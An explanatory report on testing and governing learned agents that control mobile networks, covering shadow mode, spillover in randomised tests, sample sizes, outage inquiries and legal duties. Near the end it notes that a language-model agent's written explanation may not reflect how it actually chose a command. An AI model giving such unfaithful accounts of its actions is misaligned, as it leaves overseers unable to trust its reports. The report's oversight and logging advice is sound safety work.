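Replay can be used to reject an agent that proposes absurd settings, but it is a poor way to choose between several reasonable ones. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, simulated a firm that used old records to rank six discount policies. The discounts in the records were chosen at random and covered every option, but one standard method produced a ranking almost unrelated to the policies' true values (a correlation of −0.04). Customers responded according to the discounts they had come to expect, and the best policy, which offered none, led to expectations that random discounts rarely produced. With records from seven different past policies, the correlation rose to 0.70. A mobile operator's records would similarly be more useful if they covered long periods under different settings.

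Shadow mode exposes the agent to the delays and gaps of live measurements. In *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026), a study of upgrades to agents that control machines such as robots, shadow mode revealed 25 problems per test run that isolated tests had missed. Eight of these were unstable retries, which appeared only under live timing.

The network doesn't respond to an agent in shadow mode because the agent's changes aren't applied, so the log could make the agent seem more aggressive than it would be in service. Suppose an agent checks a cell every 15 minutes and raises a neighbour's handover offset by 1 dB if the cell is over 80% full. In service, two increases might relieve the cell, and the agent would then stop. In shadow mode, if the cell stays crowded for three hours, the agent proposes 12 increases.

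Shadow mode could also make a reckless agent look sensible. In the earlier example of delayed measurements, an agent's overcorrections made the loads of two cells swing more and more widely. In shadow mode, the agent's corrections have no effect, so the swings never start. Engineers could use a model to predict what the corrections would do, but the live test is partly meant to check that model.

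Shadow mode is therefore best for checking whether proposals arrive on time, stay within limits and differ from the baseline policy's choices. Engineers should examine each difference, because an agent that agrees with the baseline 99% of the time can only help or harm through the other 1% of its decisions.

### Why cells are not independent test units

Once the agent controls live cells, assigning half the cells to it at random and comparing them with the rest can mislead. Neighbouring cells share users and interfere with each other, so the agent can improve its own cell by pushing users to a neighbour.

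Suppose cells A and B each have 40 active users who share 200 Mbit/s equally. The table shows what happens if the agent pushes 10 users out of any cell it controls. The figures are illustrative.

| | Users in A | Rate per user in A | Users in B | Rate per user in B | Average for all users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline in both cells | 40 | 5.0 Mbit/s | 40 | 5.0 Mbit/s | 5.0 Mbit/s |
| Agent in A only | 30 | 6.7 Mbit/s | 50 | 4.0 Mbit/s | 5.0 Mbit/s |
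| Agent in both cells | 40 | 5.0 Mbit/s | 40 | 5.0 Mbit/s | 5.0 Mbit/s |

A test with the agent in A only would find that its users get 67% more than B's, although the average user gains nothing.

*Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks* (Spang, Hannan and colleagues, 2021) defines T(p) as the average result for units that use a new method when a share p of all units use it, and C(p) as the average result for the other units.

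measured difference = T(p) − C(p)

total effect = T(1) − C(0)

spillover = C(p) − C(0)

The operator wants to know the total effect, which is the difference between using the agent everywhere and using it nowhere. In the example, the measured difference is 2.7 Mbit/s, the total effect is zero and the spillover is −1 Mbit/s.

In a laboratory test, Spang and colleagues had ten programs share one link. Programs that opened two connections got twice the throughput of those that opened one, regardless of how many programs were in each group. When all ten opened two, throughput was the same as when all ten opened one, but the share of data they had to resend tripled.

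Spillover can also hide a benefit. Spang and colleagues at Stanford and Netflix tested a cap on the data rate of Netflix videos, using two similar links to the same internet provider that were both congested at peak times. For five days, they capped 95% of sessions on one link and 5% on the other, covering about 14 million sessions in total. Within each link, capped sessions had about 5% lower throughput than uncapped ones, so a test on either link alone would have suggested that the cap was harmful. But capped sessions on the mostly capped link had 12% higher throughput than uncapped sessions on the other link. The few uncapped sessions on the mostly capped link had 16% higher throughput than those same sessions on the other link, because they shared the capacity that the cap had freed.

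This comparison required two nearly identical links. The researchers compared them for a week beforehand and found no significant difference in throughput, though one link had 20% more sessions with interrupted playback. Netflix has thousands of such links, but only these two were suitable. A mobile operator is unlikely to find two identical districts.

### Four ways to measure the effect

| Design | What it can establish | Main weakness |
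|---|---|---|
| Before and after | Service changed when the agent took over | Traffic, weather or software may have changed too |
| Matched areas | Service changed more than in similar areas | The areas may differ in ways nobody measured |
| Randomised clusters | The agent caused the average difference, if few users cross between clusters | It needs many clusters |
| Switching on and off by period | The agent caused the difference in this area, if its effects fade quickly | Effects can carry over into the next period |

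A before-and-after test can detect a sudden, severe failure, but it is weak evidence of a modest gain. This is the main doubt about the Huawei, Samsung and CaRL trials.

Reports of those trials don't mention comparison cells, but the operator can use cells in a matched area without the agent. The operator can test this method by applying it to earlier months, when neither area had the agent. If it often finds differences as large as the agent's apparent effect in those months, the result is weak evidence that the agent had an effect.

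For a randomised test, the operator can use its handover records to group cells into clusters that exchange few users. *Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing* (2026) notes that clustering reduces the effective sample size and requires stable clusters. *Estimating Causal Effects in Networks with Cluster-Based Bandits* (2025) describes making the two groups more alike by pairing similar clusters and randomly giving the new treatment to one cluster in each pair.

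An operator that simply counts whether the agent or the baseline does better in each pair needs at least six pairs to reach the usual 5% significance level, even if the same one does better every time. If the agent has no effect, each is equally likely to do better in any pair. The chance of the same one doing better in every pair is then 6.25% with five pairs and 3.1% with six.

Leaving out the cells on the edge of each cluster reduces spillover, but it also discards data. In a square cluster of 49 cells, 24 are on the edge, so this removes about half of them. In a square cluster of 400, it removes only 19%. The operator should still watch the excluded cells, since the agent may have pushed users there.

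Switching the agent on and off lets an operator compare results with and without it in the same area. Rawat's review describes BCOOLER, a learned controller for the cooling systems of two commercial buildings. It alternated daily with the existing controller for about three months at each site. The researchers discarded data from the two hours after each switch and compared periods with similar outdoor temperatures and building loads. BCOOLER reduced energy use by 9% at one site and 13% at the other.

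On a mobile network, after turning the agent off, the operator would have to discard measurements until the agent's effects faded. For example, phones moved to another cell by a raised offset may not return when the offset is reset. The operator should also count each on or off period as one observation, however many calls it contains, because the same weather and events affect them all. If the agent keeps learning, later periods test a different policy from earlier ones.

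Operators can combine designs whose weaknesses differ. Rawat reports that the ride-hailing company DiDi alternates its methods by time slice, then confirms the result by comparing changes across cities. As a gradual release gives the agent more cells, operators can also compare nearby baseline cells with distant ones. If service changes more in the nearby cells, spillover is a likely cause. Spang and colleagues used their Netflix data to simulate gradual release and switching by period, and both designs had much less error than the ordinary test.

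*MANATEE* suggests comparing two versions of an xApp on base stations with similar traffic, or on separate network slices. Slices in the same cell have similar radio conditions, but they could affect each other if they share capacity.

### How many calls a test needs

Dropped calls are rare, so small changes in their rate are hard to detect. The approximate number of calls needed in each group is

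n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two drop rates. The value 1.96 sets the two-sided significance level at 5%, and 0.84 gives the test 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real. To detect a rise from 0.20% to 0.22%, the operator needs about 820,000 calls per group.

The formula assumes that calls are independent, but calls in the same cell on the same day share its faults, crowds and weather. If each cell-day has m calls with a correlation of ρ between them, the required number grows by a factor of

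1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 1,000 calls per cell-day and a correlation of 0.005, the factor is 1 + 999 × 0.005, or about 6. Each group then needs about 4.9 million calls, which is 4,930 cell-days, or 176 cells for four weeks. Choosing busier cells hardly helps, since each group would still need about 4,200 cell-days with 10,000 calls per cell-day and the same correlation. The true number is probably higher, because results from the same cell on different days are also correlated.

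Under the same assumptions, a trial of CaRL's size (24 cells for five days under each policy) would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.20% to 0.35%, but would usually miss a smaller one.

A result of "no significant rise" can therefore mean that the trial was too small to detect one. Suppose 20 cells under the agent and 20 comparison cells each drop 0.20% of calls over four weeks. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about ±0.04 percentage points, so a rise to 0.24% is still possible. For this reason, the condition for the third stage is based on the largest rise consistent with the data. With 4,930 cell-days per group, the interval would shrink to about ±0.014 points, so the operator can set a stricter limit for wider use.

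If engineers test each day's data separately at the 5% level, they have a 76% chance of at least one false alarm in 28 days. They should therefore use daily checks only to stop the trial for large losses, and leave the precise comparison until the planned end.

Outages are too rare for this kind of comparison. If an agent runs for 90 independent days without one, the highest daily rate q that is still possible at 95% confidence satisfies

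(1 − q)⁹⁰ = 0.05

which gives q ≈ 3.3%, or about 12 outages a year. A quick approximation is three divided by the number of days. To rule out a daily rate above one in 1,000, the operator would need about 3,000 days without an outage, or more than eight years. Running the agent in 100 cells for 30 days supplies 3,000 cell-days, but they aren't independent if one faulty update could disable all the cells at once.

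### Microsoft's trial on 25 million calls

Microsoft trained a policy offline and then ran a large randomised test of it, although in a video-calling service instead of a radio network. *Human-in-the-Loop Bandwidth Estimation*, by Khairy, Mittag and colleagues, describes the policy, which estimates how much data a Teams call can send. Too high an estimate causes congestion and may freeze the video, while too low an estimate makes the picture worse than it needs to be. Teams had been using hand-written rules to make this estimate.

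The researchers first built a reward that reflects the call quality users notice. People rated the audio and video of test recordings from 1 to 5, and models learned to predict the ratings. Smaller models then learned to produce similar scores from measurements such as lost packets and frame rate, so Teams could score real calls without access to the audio or video. The reward is a weighted average of the audio and video scores.

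The training data consisted of about a million traces from real calls under the old rules. Like CaRL's, the learning method favours recorded choices that did better than expected. The trained neural network updates its estimate every 60 milliseconds, and each update takes about 0.6 milliseconds.

In a testbed with 30 sets of network conditions, the new estimator raised the average reward by 0.085. In its worst case, the reward was only 0.008 lower than under the old rules. Microsoft first ran the estimator in shadow mode for a small group of users, then gradually released it to larger groups. The final two-week test covered more than 25 million randomly assigned calls.

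| Measure | Old rules | Learned estimator | Relative change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio score | 4.4701 | 4.4702 | +0.00% | 0.006 |
| Video score | 4.1700 | 4.1721 | +0.05% | 7 × 10⁻³⁸ |
| Rated calls that users found poor | 1.80% | 1.60% | −11.41% | 0.022 |

The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the estimator had no effect. With so many calls, even tiny differences have low p-values, and Khairy and colleagues call the audio gain practically negligible. The video gain is also very small, at about 0.002 points. This is roughly one-fortieth of the gain in the testbed, probably because the testbed included many poor connections and most real calls have good ones.

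The fall in poor calls matters more, and the researchers had named it as the main measure in advance, but it covers only calls that users chose to rate. If the two groups were equal in size, a p-value of 0.022 corresponds to only about 40,000 independent rated calls in each, with a 95% interval for the reduction of roughly 2% to 21%. The estimator probably did reduce poor calls, but the true reduction could be much smaller or larger than the reported 11.41%.

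Calls are easier to randomise than cells because there are millions of them, most use separate connections, and the estimator's effects largely end with the call. Cells are far fewer and continually exchange users with their neighbours. Calls aren't fully independent either, since two in the same office may share a link. If the new estimator sends more data on one call, it could slow another that uses the old estimator, and the test would exaggerate the new one's advantage.

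### What "live" means in telecom papers

Rawat says evidence of a production deployment has to document what the learner controlled, how it reached production, which safeguards and fallbacks it had, and how its developers measured the effects. Few systems in the review meet this standard, because many papers described as "real-world" report only simulations or tests on old records. The Teams paper describes all of these except the fallback.

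In telecom papers, "live" and "real-world" can refer to several different things.

| What is real | Example | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Some of the data | CellPilot | How the network would respond to the agent |
| The software and computers | ARGOS | How the agent would affect customers |
| Customers' service, for a few days | CaRL | Seasonal changes and rare failures |
| Customers' service, in regular use | The Teams estimator | Very rare failures |

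*ARGOS* (2026) calls five paired runs on a testbed a "live trial". In these runs, agents allocated computing resources to services. The paper states that the results support the system's feasibility on that testbed but don't guarantee that the system would meet its service commitments elsewhere.

Rawat finds that carefully measured gains over established systems are typically about 1% or 2%, while gains in simulations and tests on old records range from tens of percent to more than 100%. Telecom trials often report live gains well above 2%. These gains may be real where the old settings were poor, but they need stronger evidence than a comparison of two different weeks.

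CellPilot achieved a large gain in simulation, but nobody has yet tested it on a live network. In *Cells on Autopilot*, Illian, Khalili and colleagues (2026) trained it to adjust six settings that determine which cell an idle phone chooses. They built a simulator from the cell locations and configurations of a major Brazilian operator. In unseen scenarios, the best version raised median throughput by 167% over the operator's settings, although the researchers had to estimate some missing values in those settings.

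The operator's data suggest that these settings matter. Across 15 cells in one city, throughput per phone differed by up to a factor of two between two configurations with roughly similar loads. But the simulator leaves out much of what could reduce the gain on a real network. It assumes that background noise, not interference from other cells, limits data rates, which could overstate the benefit of moving phones to weaker cells. It also uses a simple model of how signals fade with distance, and the phones stood still in training. When they moved at 30 km/h in a later test, the same version's gain fell to 125%.

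Illian and colleagues say a real test requires close collaboration with operators, which they were still seeking. CellPilot applies the same six settings to every cell in an area, so an operator testing it couldn't randomise individual cells. The operator would have to randomise whole districts, or switch the agent on and off by period and, after each switch, discard data until idle phones have had time to choose their cells again.

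## Preparing for outages and meeting legal duties

Even a careful live test can't rule out a rare fault that cuts off thousands of people at once. An operator should prepare for such a fault before giving an agent control of many cells. Official inquiries into past outages are the best guide to what can go wrong.

### Why network faults endanger people

Many essential services depend on public mobile networks. Telstra, Australia's largest operator, had a nationwide outage in July 2026. The Australian Rail Track Corporation paused trains because it uses Telstra's 4G network to talk to drivers, according to IBTimes UK's *Telstra Outage Update*. An outage at Telstra's competitor Optus in November 2023 affected banks, transport operators and healthcare providers, according to the Parliament of Australia's *The Optus network outage*. Power cuts and network outages can prolong each other, because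 base stations need electricity and the crews who repair power lines need phones.

The most direct danger is a failed emergency call. A phone that can't find its own network can usually make an emergency call through another operator's. But if its own network's base station is still transmitting, the phone may stay connected to it even though the equipment behind it has failed. A half-working network can therefore be worse for emergency calls than one that is completely off. This problem occurred in all three outages below.

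### Three outages and their causes

| | Rogers, Canada, July 2022 | AT&T, United States, February 2024 | Optus, Australia, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change | Staff deleted a filter from routers | An employee added misconfigured equipment | Optus and Nokia upgraded a firewall by the wrong method |
| Duration | About 26 hours | At least 12 hours | 13–14 hours |
| Time to find or undo the fault | About 14 hours to find it | Almost 2 hours to undo it | About 13 hours to understand it |
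| Harm | More than 12 million customers lost service, and many could not call 911 | More than 92 million calls failed, including over 25,000 to 911 | More than 450 emergency calls failed |

People planned and made all three changes, and there is no sign that a learned policy was involved. The outages are evidence about the risks of changing a network, not about how often learning agents fail.

Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), commissioned by the Canadian regulator, the CRTC, traces a Rogers outage to a deleted filter. The filter had limited how many internet routes the outer routers passed to the core routers. Without it, the core routers received more routes than they could hold, and all of them failed within 15 minutes. Rogers had not set an overload limit on them. Its mobile and fixed-line services shared this core, so both stopped.

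The deletion was part of the sixth step in a seven-step upgrade. Rogers had rated the upgrade as high risk, but its risk-assessment algorithm factored in the success of earlier steps and rated this one as low risk. That rating exempted the change from laboratory tests and higher approval. Xona Partners don't describe the algorithm as learned. An operator could make the same mistake with an agent by weakening checks on one kind of decision because the agent has a long record of success with another kind.

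Rogers' engineers couldn't reach the routers remotely because the management network ran through the failed core. Many engineers also relied on Rogers phones, so the company had to send SIM cards from other operators to its sites. Staff had made several changes that night and at first suspected the wrong one. Rogers took almost four hours to notify the companies that deliver 911 calls.

An automatic safeguard at AT&T turned a local error into a national outage. According to the FCC's *February 22, 2024 AT&T Mobility Network Outage Report and Findings*, an employee loaded a faulty configuration, and equipment further along the network passed the error on. Three minutes after the change, the network disconnected every device from voice and 5G data services to keep the error from spreading. The company's procedures required a colleague to review the configuration, but nobody did, and no technical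 control stopped another employee from loading it.

Undoing the change did not end the outage, because all the phones tried to reconnect at once. The FCC, the US communications regulator, counted more than 125 million affected devices. Reconnecting that many evenly over ten hours would take about 3,500 registrations a second, and doing it in ten minutes would take more than 200,000. Rogers handled reconnection better by letting phones back on gradually, which it had learned to do after an outage in 2021.

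Optus commissioned an independent review from Kerry Schott, an infrastructure executive. TelSoc, an Australian telecommunications society, reports that Optus had rated the firewall upgrade as low risk. According to the broadcaster RNZ, Optus gave its contractor Nokia incorrect instructions, and Nokia chose a method that shut down equipment without redirecting the calls. Ordinary calls still went through by another route, but emergency calls did not.

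Optus's measurements looked normal, and it wasn't monitoring emergency calls separately, iTnews' *Optus firewall upgrade behind 13-hour Triple Zero outage* reports. Optus handles up to 51.3 million mobile calls on a typical day, so 450 failures would raise the overall failure rate by about 0.001 percentage points, which is too small for any limit on average dropped calls to detect. Five people told an Optus call centre that their emergency calls weren't working, but the centre didn't escalate the reports, according to AAP's *Optus sued by watchdog over triple zero network outage*.

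Phones on only 66 of 605 numbers switched to another operator, according to iTnews' *Telstra emergency call ops did not spot Optus triple zero outage*.

Early counts of the harm were unreliable. According to Chisholm's *Senate Estimates Opening Statement*, Optus first told the government that its 2025 outage had affected up to ten calls. After its 2023 outage, Optus reported 229 failed emergency calls, then corrected the figure to at least 2,697. Early reports linked four deaths to the 2025 outage, but Information Age's *Optus faces $250m Triple Zero lawsuit* (2026) links two.

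### Requirements for an operator

| Requirement | Reason | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Management access that doesn't depend on the network it manages | Rogers' staff had to travel to the routers | Cut the normal link to a test site and restore the site through the backup |
| A limit on how much can change at once | One error at AT&T affected every customer | Try to send a harmless change to more sites than the limit allows |
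| Emergency-call tests after each change | Ordinary calls at Optus still worked | Make test calls by every route, and check that phones switch networks when the core fails |
| Manual control that staff have practised | Rogers had response plans but could not carry them out well | Have the night shift turn the agent off and run the network without it |
| Gradual reconnection | Phones overloaded AT&T's registration systems | Measure how many registrations a second the systems can handle |

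The operator has to arrange test calls with the emergency services so that the tests don't delay real calls. Drills also need to go beyond discussion. Xona Partners recommended more than the "tabletop" exercises that Rogers introduced after its outage. Rogers has since built a separate management network and confirmed that it had carried out all the measures, according to the CRTC's *Secretary General Letter addressed to Jason Ball* (2024).

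### When many cells share a faulty model

Suppose an energy-saving agent uses one model to control 4,000 extra-capacity cells. It puts them to sleep when load in the surrounding area falls below 20% and wakes them when the load rises. At 2 a.m., a software update changes how base stations report load. A value of 0.6 now means 60%, but the agent still reads it as 0.6%.

The range check accepts the value because a load of 0.6% is possible. Neighbouring cells agree with one another because they all have the same fault. A drift detector raises an alarm, but staff dismiss it because they expected some figures to change after the update. The network is quiet at 2 a.m., so the cells should be asleep anyway and the tests after the update succeed. At 7 a.m. people start travelling to work, the agent leaves the cells asleep and the remaining cells become overloaded. (This example and its figures are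 invented.)

Sharing one model across all cells makes failures rarer but much larger. Suppose a network has 4,000 cells and any model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a given day. With a separate model in each cell, about four cells would fail every day. With one shared model, the long-run average number of cell failures would be the same, but all 4,000 cells would fail together about once every three years. The operator could run the shared model for years without seeing a failure.

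A limit set outside the agent could require 90% of the cells to be active by 6:30 a.m. The base stations should enforce it using their own clocks, since the load reports are wrong. The operator should also forbid the agent from switching off the cells that provide basic coverage. People might then have slow connections, but more of them could still make emergency calls.

The test calls at 2 a.m. would not reveal this fault, so the operator should repeat them in the first busy hour. If the calls fail, staff need authority to turn off the agent immediately and a way to wake the cells without the agent's controller. At 200 cells every two minutes, waking them all would take 40 minutes. Staff who have practised this will know which areas to restore first and can prevent the agent from putting the cells back to sleep.

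### Does the EU AI Act cover a radio optimiser?

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes extra duties on AI systems it classes as high-risk. One category covers systems intended as "safety components" in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure. The Act takes its definition of digital infrastructure from a separate directive on critical services, whose list includes public mobile networks. What counts as a safety component is harder to determine.

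The Act's general definition includes a component whose failure endangers people's health or safety. An agent that could stop emergency calls might meet it. But recital 55, which explains the infrastructure category, is narrower. It refers to systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function. Its examples are water-pressure monitors and fire-alarm controls in data centres. A recital helps courts interpret a law but isn't binding by itself.

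On the narrower reading, an agent that only improves speed or saves energy is probably not high-risk. A learned shield that prevents the loss of emergency coverage is more likely to be high-risk, as is an agent meant to restore coverage after a site fails. An operator could therefore have a high-risk shield and an agent that is not high-risk. A shield that only follows rules written by people would normally fall outside the Act's definition of an AI system.

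The Act required the European Commission to publish guidelines with practical examples by 2 February 2026, but the Commission missed that date. Operators should check the latest version, even if it is a draft, for examples involving mobile networks. The guidelines will show how the Commission interprets the Act, but courts can interpret it differently.

The duties for this category were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that year postponed them to 2 December 2027. Systems already in service by then are covered only if their design later changes significantly, so an operator should ask whether a planned retraining or new version would count as such a change.

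If an agent is high-risk, its provider must manage risks, control the quality of training data, document the agent, and design it so that it records events automatically and people can oversee and stop it. The provider must also assess whether the agent meets these requirements before selling it or putting it into service. The operator must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the agent, keep its logs for at least six months, and assign trained people to oversee it. An operator that builds its own agent has both sets of duties.

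If an agent learns in service, the provider must also reduce the risk that the agent's outputs distort its future inputs, as when the agent puts a cell to sleep and the cell's records then show no demand. The provider can avoid a new assessment of changes made by learning only if it planned for them in the original one. If a high-risk system causes a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, the provider must report it within two days of becoming aware of it.

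### Laws on outages and emergency calls

Other laws apply whether or not an agent is high-risk, and whether a person or a program caused the fault.

| Rule | Legal force | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| NIS2 Directive, European Union | Binding through each member country's law | Give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within another month |
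| FCC outage rules, United States | Binding | Notify the FCC within 120 minutes of discovering a reportable outage, file an initial report within 72 hours and a final one within 30 days, and warn affected 911 centres as soon as possible |
| Emergency-call rules, Australia | Binding | Carry emergency calls, and check on callers whose calls failed in a significant outage |
| Best practices endorsed by the FCC | Voluntary | Prepare to undo changes, and test them before and after installation |
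| Open RAN specifications and TM Forum's autonomy levels | Voluntary, unless a contract requires them | Follow common interfaces or definitions |

NIS2 is mainly a cybersecurity law, but its definition of an incident covers any event that compromises the availability of a network service. An agent's mistake can therefore be reportable even if nobody attacked the network. The directive also requires operators to plan for continuity of service and manage risks from suppliers, and it requires senior management to approve these measures.

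Under US rules as the FCC described them in July 2024, wireless providers must report an outage if it lasts at least 30 minutes and potentially affects 900,000 user-minutes of calling or a 911 centre, among other criteria. If 20,000 people couldn't make calls in the energy-saving example, the outage would reach the user-minute threshold after 45 minutes. By then the FCC had also adopted more detailed rules for warning 911 centres, but they had not yet taken effect.

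Late reports can be expensive even if the regulator does not determine what caused the outage. Charter, a US cable company, agreed to pay $15 million after it failed to notify more than a thousand 911 centres of an outage on time and missed hundreds of other reporting deadlines, according to the Benton Institute's *FCC Settles 911 Rule Investigation with Charter for $15M*. The FCC's *In the Matter of AT&T Enterprises, LLC* records that AT&T paid $950,000 over a shorter outage in August 2023. The FCC referred the 2024 outage for possible enforcement but had not imposed a penalty by August of that year, according to RCR Wireless' *FCC settles network outage issues with AT&T, Altice*.

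The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Encourages Communications Service Providers to Implement* (2024) concluded that established best practices could probably have prevented or reduced the 2024 outage. It encouraged operators to follow them but did not impose a legal duty to do so.

The Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA) has taken Optus to court over the 2025 outage. ACMA (2026) alleges 1,005 breaches of the emergency-call rules, with a maximum penalty of 250,000 Australian dollars each, or about 251 million in total. The court has yet to decide the case. Optus companies had already paid more than 12 million dollars in penalties over the 2023 outage.

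Checking on people whose emergency calls failed takes many staff. After its July 2026 outage, Telstra carried out 639 welfare checks. By the following afternoon, 230 people had replied by text that they were safe and seven had said they needed help. Telstra had to phone the other 402, and it referred 170 of those cases to the police. An operator therefore needs an accurate list of failed emergency calls within hours.

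In late 2025, Australia's Triple Zero Custodian, who oversees the emergency-call service, asked for a direction requiring Optus to explain its outage procedures and its testing before system changes, according to ACMA's *Action on telco consumer protections* (2026). ACMA also registered an updated code on emergency calling. The industry writes these codes, but ACMA can order a company to comply with one once it is registered.

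### Records for reconstructing a decision

Telstra's 2026 outage shows how a missing record can undermine later decisions. Technicians had reconfigured a time server to fix a fault but hadn't documented the change, according to Information Age's *Telstra ignored bug before 8.8 million-user outage*. Staff later decided the server didn't need an update because it concerned a feature they believed they weren't using, but the undocumented change had made the update relevant. After maintenance, the server set its date back 1,024 weeks to 2006, and the network began rejecting calls.

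For each decision by an agent, an operator should store enough information to answer six questions.

| Question | What to store |
|---|---|
| Which programs were involved? | Versions of the policy, the shield and the base-station software |
| What information did the agent have? | Every input, with its source, unit and age |
| What did the agent propose? | The action, its probability and any random number used to choose it |
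| Why did the action go ahead? | The shield's result and reason, and the name of anyone who approved it |
| What changed? | The old setting, the new one and the base station's confirmation |
| What happened afterwards? | Later performance indicators, including emergency test calls |

The records also need to include changes made by staff. A sequence number on each record preserves the order of events if a clock fails, as Telstra's did.

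Complete records of slow decisions take little storage. An agent that makes 96,000 decisions a day and stores 2 kilobytes for each would produce about 35 gigabytes in six months. Link adaptation produces far too many decisions to keep them all. At 200 bytes per millisecond, the last five minutes take up 60 megabytes per cell. A base station could hold those minutes in temporary storage and save them if an alarm sounds. It could also save a small random sample from normal operation.

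An operator using a language-model agent should store the agent's instructions, the text it retrieved and every command it sent to another program. If an outside supplier runs the model, the operator may be unable to run the same version again. The agent's written explanation is useful but may not reflect how it arrived at a command, so investigators should rely first on the commands and inputs.

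Operators should store copies of the records where staff can reach them during an outage, since Rogers' engineers initially couldn't read the error logs on their failed routers. They can test the records by choosing a past decision each month and asking an engineer who wasn't involved to reproduce it. If the stored inputs and policy version don't lead to the recorded action, something is missing from the record. In the energy-saving example, the engineer would find a load of 0.6 with no unit and a change of software version at 2 a.m.
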